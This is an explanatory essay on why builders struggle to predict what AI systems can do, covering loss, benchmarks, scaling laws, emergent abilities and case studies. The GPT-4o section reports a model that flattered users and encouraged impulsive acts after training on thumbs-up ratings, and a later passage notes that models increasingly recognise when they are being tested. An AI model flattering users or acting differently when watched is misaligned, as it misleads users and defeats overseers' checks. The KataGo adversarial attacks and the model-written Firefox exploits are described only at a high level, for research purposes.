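# Why it is hard to judge what AI systems can do, and why their builders are often surprised

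## How AI models are made and how their capabilities are judged

The capabilities of an AI system are the things it can do when someone uses it well, such as translating a contract or finding the fault in a program. They differ from what the system usually does for ordinary users, and from the effects it has on the world once people have it. Builders are the people and companies that train an AI system and can test it before anyone else. Unlike an engineer who knows in advance what load a bridge will carry, they often learn what a system can do only by testing it after training, and sometimes only after releasing it.

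It is hard to judge what AI systems can do because of how they are made. In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasted them with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but nobody writes the function by which an AI system summarises a financial document. He describes such systems, in a phrase borrowed from Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, as "grown more than they are built". OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques harness the results of a single, simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, even though AI may look from a distance like a collection of techniques that each target one capability.

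The predictor is a neural network, a web of simple processing units in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the data and the training procedure, and the procedure then sets the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers come to detect edges and simple shapes and whose deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, although no programmer has coded an edge or a face. A builder can read every weight and still not know what the network can do. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's researchers do not understand how their models do most of what they do. Builders therefore have to run a model to find out what it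 can do.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Builders gather text from across the internet, often with images and sound, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and computes the error. It works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It then repeats the process with more text. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

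The training loop contains no reference to translation, arithmetic or chemistry, so a network improves at these only so far as they help it predict the next token. To continue "The capital of Kenya is" correctly, the network must somehow hold a fact in its weights. To continue a long column of worked sums, it helps if the weights also hold something like a method of addition. The builders don't decide which facts and methods end up in the weights, or when during training they do.

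Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. If a user asks a question, a base model may answer it or may produce five more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. It includes further training on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training program adjusts the weights to make outputs with a high reward more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks whether an answer is right. Builders have also used reinforcement learning to train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these "reasoning" models made large gains on hard problems in mathematics,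 science and code.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, offers a rough division of labour in which pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A builder can change what the whole system can do months after training has ended by adding a tool or allowing more computing time per answer, without altering the model's weights. Builders also test before training ends, typically alternating between post-training and tests until the results satisfy them.

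### Loss and perplexity

During pretraining, builders mainly watch the loss, which is the average error of the model's predictions on text it has not seen. A lower loss is better. The text has to be new because the model could otherwise score well by memorising. For example, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of material from its own codebase that it keeps out of training.

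Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees "I" and gives some probability to "really"; it sees "I really" and gives some probability to "like"; and so on. Only the probability of the word that actually follows counts. For each such word one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability, then averages:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

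Suppose the model gives the three correct next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, and their average, 1.386, is the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which here is 4. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had to pick each word from four equally likely candidates. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

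Because loss is an average, models with different strengths can have the same loss. A second model that gave each of the three words a probability of 0.25 would also have a loss of 1.386 and a perplexity of 4, though it would be worse than the first at predicting "really" and better at predicting "chocolate". The same thing happens over millions of words. Commas and stock phrases count as much as the one word on which a chemical argument depends, so a fall in loss shows that a model predicts text better, but not which skills it has gained. Loss is still useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool and notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Raschka stresses that loss does not measure success at tasks, but is struck by how well it tracks the performance people perceive.

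Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that builders split text into tokens differently and use different data, both of which affect the score. In the worked example, a builder might split "chocolate" into two tokens, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5. Their product is 0.125, so the model predicts the whole word exactly as well as before. But the total of 4.159 is now averaged over four tokens instead of three, so the loss drops to 1.04 and the perplexity to about 2.8.

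Mowshowitz also objects that the measure covers only pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes the gain largely to reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves out.

### Benchmarks and elicitation

Builders and outsiders mostly use benchmarks to find out what a trained model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can give different models the same test. MMLU, released in 2020, is a simple one. It consists of undergraduate-level multiple-choice questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and the score is the percentage of right answers. Random guessing yields 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and, in 2025,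 GPT-4.1 90.2%. By then there was little room for higher scores, since about 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors.

A benchmark score is an average too, and two systems with the same score can be very different to work with. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads, so its passengers can look at a map before deciding whether to get in. Another has trouble with fog, so its passengers can check the weather. Two others have failures that follow no simple pattern in the road or the weather, so the average is of little use to their passengers.

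Researchers call the capabilities of present AI systems jagged, which means that a system does some hard tasks very well and fails at some that people find easy. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to the end of 2025, report that systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level at a time when models still often did poorly at counting the objects in a picture. In a person, success at the harder task would be fair evidence of success at the easier one. An examiner who makes the same inference about AI will overestimate some of a system's abilities because it succeeds at hard tasks, and underestimate others because it fails at easy ones.

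The result also depends on how the tester runs the test. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, through better prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that models were bad at adding large numbers when they had to give the sum at once, but did far better when the prompt told them to work step by step. Two testers could therefore have examined the same model and reached opposite conclusions about whether it could add.

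This makes a success stronger evidence than a failure. When a model solves a problem that is new to it, the tester knows it can solve that problem, but when it fails, the tester knows only that it failed with one prompt, one set of tools and one allowance of computing time. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues write, it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform some dangerous task. How hard a tester should try to get a good result depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who worries about misuse needs to know the best performance a determined person could get out of a model, while an employer choosing a model for a whole office cares more about what staff will get in everyday use.

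### Forecasting, measuring and estimating effects

People who argue about "what AI can do" are often making different judgements. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists ten very different situations in which someone needs to predict how an AI system will turn out. In one, a technology company wants to forecast a model's capability, meaning how well it will do on given tasks, before training it. The company knows only the planned amount of computing power, the amount of data and the size of the network. It can extrapolate from smaller models, which is a well-established way to predict loss, but predicting performance on a particular task from loss is much less reliable.

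Another item in the list describes a team of data scientists who want to know which of several existing models will correctly convert messy forms into tidy tables. This is a measurement problem, because the team can run the models. They may still choose unrepresentative forms or a poor prompt, but more testing will usually bring them closer to the answer.

Estimating the effects of using a model is a different sort of problem, because testing the model by itself cannot settle it. Suppose a software firm plans to give its programmers an AI assistant and wants to know how many working hours it will save over the next six months. The answer depends on the assistant, but also on the programmers, the state of the firm's code and how much checking the work needs. Another question on the list, whether long use of a chatbot will leave people less able to solve problems alone, also depends on more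 than the model.

A person can judge an AI tool's capability correctly and still misjudge how it will affect their work. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of experienced programmers who worked on complex coding tasks with the AI tools then available. The programmers believed that AI was making them more productive, but it slowed them down by 19%. They may have been right that the tools could write working code and wrong to conclude that they would finish sooner. In other research that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent produced code that worked, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Some studies did find that programmers with AI assistants completed certain tasks 20 to 30% faster. The effect varies with the worker and the task, and a benchmark score includes no information about either.

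People disagree about how predictable a new model's capabilities are and about how capable existing models are. Some think nobody can foresee which specific capabilities a new model will have, even if its loss closely follows the forecast. Others think better measurement would remove most of the surprises, because smaller models already show signs of a coming capability that a sensitive enough test would detect. As for existing models, some observers think AI looks more capable than it is, because it can do things on the usual tests that it fails to do elsewhere. Others think it looks less capable than it is, because the usual tests miss abilities that better elicitation would bring out.

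## Cases in which builders were surprised by their own systems

Many stories about AI systems surprising their builders rest on thin evidence. A good case needs a date, a result that others can look up, and a record of what the builder expected, either in the builder's own words or in a document that predates the result. The earlier document is better evidence, because people often misremember what they expected once they know the outcome. It also matters who was surprised, because spectators may be amazed by something the engineers had worked towards for years. Builders may also correctly expect a system to improve but misjudge how much, or in which skills.

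By this standard several of the most famous cases are weaker than their fame suggests. The best-documented ones are mostly failures.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the leading player of the previous decade. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo left a group of stones on the lower half of the board and played elsewhere, just beneath a single white stone. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes *Wired*'s account, in which the commentators could not even begin to judge the move. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, said, "It's not a human move."

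In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), recalls that professional commentators at first thought one of AlphaGo's moves was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

AlphaGo was first trained on games between human experts, which gave it a model of the moves a person might plausibly play. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and the training reinforced whatever won. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose move 37. Self-play had trained it to favor the move anyway.

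This is good evidence that Go professionals were surprised, but much weaker evidence that the builders were. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a day-by-day record of the match, reports that AlphaGo's creative moves in that game surprised "the expert commentators" and does not mention the engineers. The engineers had given the program a way to learn that went beyond imitating people, so they had reason to expect some moves that no person would play, even if nobody could have predicted this one.

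AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game of the same match was a less celebrated surprise. It held a strong position until Lee played a brilliant move 78, which it answered with a mistake. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, about a decade earlier than many experts had predicted, but its three straight wins before that game had given little sign that it could go wrong in this way.

### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from May 2020, could pick up a task from its prompt. If a user typed a few English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word, the model would usually continue with the French for that word. Its weights did not change as it did this. This startled people outside the field, since OpenAI had trained the model only to predict text.

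OpenAI's researchers were better prepared. They had seen a weak form of the ability in GPT-2, which the company released in 2019. In their paper on GPT-3, they explained that they thought it plausible that the ability would grow strongly with size. They built a much larger model partly to find out, and the result confirmed their hunch.

GPT-3's ability to write computer code may have surprised its builders. In a 2021 paper on Codex, a later model trained specially on code, OpenAI researchers recalled that early tests had shown GPT-3 producing simple programs from descriptions in English. They found this exciting because nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to do it. But the skill may still have been foreseeable. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* calls code-writing by such models "impressive but not too surprising", because the internet holds so much code to imitate.

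The same article treats another finding as more remarkable. At a conference in March 2023, the philosopher Raphaël Millière gave GPT a program that calculates the 83rd Fibonacci number (each number in the sequence is the sum of the two before it). GPT produced the correct output, which means it had in some way carried out the program's steps. When Millière asked for the number directly, GPT got it wrong, so it had probably not memorised the answer. The model was already in public use when Millière discovered this skill. Its builders may have known about the skill or may never have looked for it.

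ChatGPT's popularity surprised its builders. OpenAI put it online on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", a label for something a company wants feedback on, and it had a million users within five days. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the work, told *MIT Technology Review* a few months later, when the result was already known, that he had expected it to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public.

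Schulman and others had misjudged the public's response. ChatGPT was closely related to models that programmers had been able to rent from OpenAI for months, but it had further training for conversation and a simple chat window. The company knew roughly what the model could do, but not how many people would want it once they could talk to it without writing code.

### OpenAI's first reasoning results

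In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls the night in mid-2023 when a research project called RLSlow produced its first convincing results, which gave the team confidence that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. Pachocki and a colleague, Szymon, stayed at the office that night, thinking more about the "sobering fact" that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes than about benchmark numbers or products.

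Pachocki's account conveys something closer to shock that a bet had succeeded than surprise at an unexpected result. He does not describe an earlier expectation that the results overturned. According to the essay, OpenAI had concluded around 2017 that more computing power reliably brought better results, and it sought far more of it than it had first planned. The team was looking for a method that would scale, and it found one. The essay gives no scores from that night, and it appeared three years later, when the importance of reasoning models was widely known.

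OpenAI's researchers try to make testable predictions, but Pachocki's essay calls their large training runs experiments and adds that "we are sometimes surprised by their results". Two other remarks in the essay suggest why such surprises may become more common. Current methods tend to improve skills that are easy to measure faster than skills that are hard to measure, so the scores a builder watches may rise faster than the system's other abilities. And as a system overtakes people on more and more tasks, it becomes harder to say exactly how capable it is, because people struggle to check work above their own level.

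### The security skills of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that proved very good at both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker might use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit, because writing one takes a separate and often greater skill than finding the flaw.

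*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models vulnerabilities from the Firefox browser and asked for exploits. Its previous model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and they had a complete exploit the next morning.

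Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone. Only a month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

However, that earlier statement described an existing model and was not a forecast about the next one. Carlini and colleagues do not record what Anthropic's staff had expected of Mythos Preview. It is also unsurprising that a model with better coding skills is better at breaking code, since a programmer who understands a flaw well enough to repair it already knows part of what is needed to exploit it.

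Outside tests suggest that the size of the improvement was the part that was hard to foresee. Epoch AI, a research group that gathered scores from about fifteen security benchmarks, concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. Britain's AI Security Institute also found an improvement, but scores in the field were already rising quickly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Someone following that trend in early 2026 would have expected the next model to be better at attacks, but would have had little reason to expect the Firefox count to go from 2 to 181 in a single step.

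### KataGo and the ring of stones

David Wu published the Go program KataGo in 2019, and three years later it was the strongest one anyone could download. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They wrote that they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far better than any human player, and it had learned by playing against an opponent that was always trying to win, which should have exposed its easy weaknesses.

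The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. They trained it only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no direct access to the weights.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It steered games into positions where KataGo passed too early, then passed as well and won on points under the computer scoring rules KataGo was configured to use. It was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers blocked KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

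The researchers ran the attack again on the patched program, and the adversary found a more serious weakness. It induced KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the entire ring. KataGo normally searches possible continuations before it moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers judged it much stronger than the best humans, it lost 95.7% of 1,052 games with the patch and 97.3% of 1,000 games without it. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

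The adversary was a bad Go player, and human amateurs beat it, but people could copy its trick. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. *Human games*, the project's collection of game records, lists 14 wins for Pelrine in 15 games against a leading KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

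Wu later offered an explanation. A group of stones survives only while it has empty points beside it, which players call liberties. Each layer of KataGo's network could move information only from one point of the board to its neighbours, so a simple way to count a long group's liberties was to pass a running total from stone to stone. If a total of three arrives from the east at a stone with one liberty of its own, the total passed west is four. This works for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree. In a ring, however, the total comes back around and the network counts the same liberties two or three times, so it evaluates a group in danger of capture as safe.

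Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right, and estimated that vulnerable rings of this size arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. The simple method therefore almost always worked, so training put little pressure on the network to replace it.

Wu, KataGo's creator, called the problem intuitive "in retrospect", and it was not wholly new. In a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu described testing other Go programs a couple of years earlier and finding that they had "tons of trouble with cyclic groups". Wu therefore knew that programs of this type misjudged rings, yet enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for three years without anyone exploiting the fault, as far as Wang and colleagues know. Nobody had previously built a program that deliberately played for such positions. Against such an opponent, a flaw that seems minor in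 ordinary games can decide nearly every game.

The attempts at a fix were also surprising. In December 2022, the KataGo project began starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that already contained rings. By May 2023, the old adversary could not win one game in 50 against a new network at a low search setting. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at a search setting of 4,096 visits, still using a ring.

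In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games with a ring attack at 4,096 visits. At 512 visits, they won 91% of games with an unrelated trick. KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to the training data in February 2024. A new adversary that built a larger, oblong ring won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

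The researchers also tried two defences of their own. First, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn to beat each other, over nine rounds. The final version of KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had met, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% as much computing power beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits. They then replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in which information can pass directly between distant parts of the board. Asked earlier whether this would help, Wu had answered "I genuinely have no idea". Ring attacks beat the transformer too. The type of network therefore cannot be the whole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself has little chance to discover what both players misjudge.

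Each trained defence did well against the attacks used in its training, so anyone who tested KataGo only with known attacks would have wrongly concluded several times that it was fixed.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI did not announce the change in advance because, as *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, staff "expected this to be a fairly subtle update". By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. That night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

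OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up and penalised it for those they gave a thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so this reward probably pushed the model towards agreeing. Together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

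OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. The results on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it. Managers gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update.

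The trial with real users was a particularly poor safeguard here because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same sort of signal that had helped to cause the problem. A model that had learned to please people would naturally get good ratings from them. A larger trial would only have measured more precisely how much the model pleased users, which was the wrong thing to measure.

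This case is one of the best documented, with an expectation, exact dates and a detailed account from the builder within days. However, it concerns a model's usual behaviour rather than its capabilities. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) describes other unexpected conduct that testers saw during 2026, some of it devious.

### Google's Bengali claim

On 16 April 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* said that a Google model had adapted, on its own, to Bengali, a language it had not been trained to know. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, told the programme that after very little prompting in Bengali, the model could translate all of it. Many viewers took this to mean that the model had taught itself a language from scratch.

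Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who had worked at Google, replied within days. She took the model in question to be PaLM, and Google's own paper on PaLM listed Bengali as about 0.026% of the training text. PaLM learned from 780 billion tokens, so that share comes to roughly 200 million tokens of Bengali, which would take a person many years to read.

A more modest version of the claim is still plausible. A model that learns to predict both Bengali and English sentences may learn to translate between them without anyone having set out to teach it. Google's engineers may well not have known how good PaLM's Bengali would be until they tried it. But that would be surprise at how much a model can learn from a small share of its data, while the broadcast came closer to suggesting that PaLM had learned Bengali without any relevant data. Outsiders could not have told which was true without a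 breakdown of the training text, which builders often keep private.

### Why such lists mislead

In most of these cases the builders were right about the general direction of progress. OpenAI's researchers thought a larger model would learn better from examples, and Anthropic was trying to make a model that was better at code. They were less able to predict which skills would appear, how much a system would improve, or where a strong system would fail. The usual tests also did not cover the most damaging faults. KataGo had practised against itself, and GPT-4o's trial users judged it by much the same standard used in its training.

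People usually found explanations soon after the event: the internet contained code, the data included Bengali, and a method of counting that works on a line of stones fails on a ring. But an explanation that is easy to find afterwards may have been one of many plausible stories beforehand, so the surprises may have been harder to avoid than they look. Wu understood KataGo's fault better than almost anyone and still could not say whether a different type of network would share it.

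The larger difficulty is that nobody collects the results that came out as expected. Carlini and colleagues mention that two earlier Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, had nearly identical results when the company tested what they could crash in roughly a thousand open-source projects. That result was published only because Mythos Preview then did so much better. Similarly, OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch, and the best known is the one it had to withdraw. Pachocki writes that training runs "sometimes" surprise OpenAI, so a great many may not.

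Builders also have reasons to publicize some surprises and not others. An unexpected strength makes a product sound powerful, and the company can choose when to announce it. Weaknesses tend to come out when users complain or when outsiders look for them, as Wang and colleagues did. Some surprises must be missing from the public record because companies kept them private, and others because nobody has yet run the test that would reveal them.

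The known cases show that builders are sometimes badly wrong about their own systems, even ones they have tested at length. But these cases are not enough to estimate how often this happens. That would require the expectations builders wrote down before each training run, including those that came true.

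## The view that specific capabilities cannot be foreseen

Builders can forecast a new model's loss quite well. People who believe that specific capabilities cannot be foreseen accept this. They argue that a builder who forecasts the loss correctly still won't know what the model will be able to do, because the loss is an average over a great deal of text and a capability is one particular skill.

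The best-known statement of this view is *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, including Amodei and Kaplan. They were building such models themselves and expected the industry to build larger ones.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. The usual form is a power law:

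L(x) = (k / x)^α

Here L is the loss and x is the amount of one resource, such as computing power, training data or the number of weights. Researchers find the constants k and α by fitting the formula to past training runs. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln L = α ln k − α ln x, which is a straight line with a slope of −α. A builder can therefore train several small models, plot their losses on logarithmic axes, draw a line through the points and extend it to estimate the loss of a model that nobody has trained.

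In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues estimated α at about 0.05 for computing power, which means that ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A loss of 3.0 would fall to about 2.67 with ten times the computing power, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. The gains are slow and expensive, but a builder can predict them. Ganguli and colleagues report only tiny deviations from the line across dozens of data points and several orders of magnitude, and they cite similar laws for images, video and mathematics.

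The law has two limits. The resources have to grow together, because a shortage of data will limit a model however many weights it has. The loss also cannot fall to zero, because no person or model could predict every word of a text. Some researchers therefore add a constant to the formula for the part of the loss that no model can remove. Ganguli and colleagues note that this constant is hard to estimate in advance, and that important capabilities may appear as a model's loss approaches it.

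### Abrupt gains in particular skills

Ganguli and colleagues contrasted this smooth curve with three examples of sudden improvement. In the first, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. In the second, the smaller versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher scored below 30% on MMLU, where guessing yields 25%, while the full model of 280 billion weights scored 60%. In the third, a hundredfold increase in the size of a Google model brought very small gains in the share of its programs that solved a given problem, but roughly doubling the size again raised that share from 6% to 13%.

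A smooth average can hide such a jump. Suppose one token in every million of the test text is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability it gives to those tokens from 10% to 90%. The model goes from nearly always wrong to nearly always right, but its average loss falls by only ln 9 divided by a million, or about 0.000002, which is too little to notice on a chart. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

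The examples vary in strength. The Gopher figures compare models with fewer than 6 billion weights to a model more than 45 times as large, so they cannot show whether the skill appeared suddenly or improved steadily in between. The Google model still failed most of the time after its jump. The addition results are better evidence because they include a point in the middle, although a forecaster who saw the 8% score there might have predicted further improvement. Some critics argue that the jumps themselves are an artefact of how researchers score the answers.

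Later in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues gave the phenomenon its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. One example is the Word in Context test, in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gets half the answers right. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which took about 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, did no better than guessing. Google's PaLM, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴, did better than chance.

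In their paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model might do badly on this test because it reads text in one direction only and cannot look ahead. This was a reasonable guess, and it pointed towards a different design. But PaLM also read in one direction, and a fivefold increase in computing power was enough for it to succeed.

Du et al. (2024) related such jumps to loss instead of size. They tested models on 12 datasets and found that on certain tasks performance stayed at the level of random guessing until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, whatever the size of the model or the amount of data. The threshold was the same for each of these tasks. A builder who knows the threshold and can predict the loss can also predict when the skill will appear. But researchers can locate a threshold only after somebody has trained a model that crosses it, so this method cannot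 predict the arrival of a skill that no model yet has.

Some capabilities remain unknown even after training, because nobody has tried the right input. Ganguli and colleagues tested whether language models could recommend products or films, a job usually given to specialised systems. To their surprise, the models got steadily better at it with size, despite very little relevant training data. They also describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for role-playing. Players found ways to make it discuss any subject, so a product with one apparent purpose gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do.

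### Why the combination encourages building

Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws remove much of the risk of investing in a larger model. A builder can estimate how much computing power, data and model size it needs to reach a given loss, and compare the cost with what a generally better model is likely to earn. Lower loss tends to go with better results on many tasks, so the investor does not need to know which tasks will improve. Scientific curiosity and prestige also motivate builders.

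The people who have to prepare for the consequences are worse off than the investor. A team worried about dangerous chemistry advice needs to know about that one skill, and general improvement is no guide to it. The natural and inexpensive method is to study the danger in a small model first, but this fails if the small model lacks the skill entirely. The forecasts that justify training the next model are therefore of little use to its builders in judging its risks. This part of the argument holds even if only a few important capabilities arrive abruptly.

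### OpenAI's loss figures

Outsiders had to argue about this using evidence from small or old models until November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that the company keeps out of training. OpenAI had tracked this measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

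Pachocki also describes what the models could do at each level. The Chinese technology site DoNews gives the fullest account of these levels in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), as follows.

| Loss | Perplexity | Capabilities that Pachocki places there |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent, natural conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: effective step-by-step reasoning, which led to OpenAI's reasoning models |
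| below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics, one after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | Unknown |

OpenAI's staff watched on their internal messaging system as a model with a loss of 0.76 produced answers to questions that researchers had thought about for years. The model solved open problems, yet perplexity had fallen only from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1, and nothing about the lower figure indicates mathematical ability.

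Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well at that level, because models will more often recognise when they are being tested.

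The unknown floor makes the problem worse. 杨 reports that Pachocki concedes nobody knows how much of the loss on a given text is unavoidable, and that near this floor a tiny fall could bring a huge gain in intelligence. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, the improvement from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. If the floor were 0.30, the second fall would remove only about a sixth. Without knowing the floor, a builder who predicts the next loss exactly still cannot tell how much of the avoidable error will be removed.

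Mowshowitz quotes a response to the chart from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart's vertical axis. The remark is hard to refute, but it is a little unfair to outsiders, who had never seen the axis and so could not have made predictions in its terms. Some people may have expected AI to solve open problems by about 2026 without predicting the loss at which it would happen.

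OpenAI's own position is better evidence for the view. Its researchers had the figures for years and knew what each earlier model could do, so they should be the people most able to predict capabilities from the curve they drew. Yet its chief scientist names the next range of losses at which he expects something important and declines to guess what it will be. He may be cautious in public, and his ignorance does not prove that prediction is impossible.

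### The steep fall of 2026

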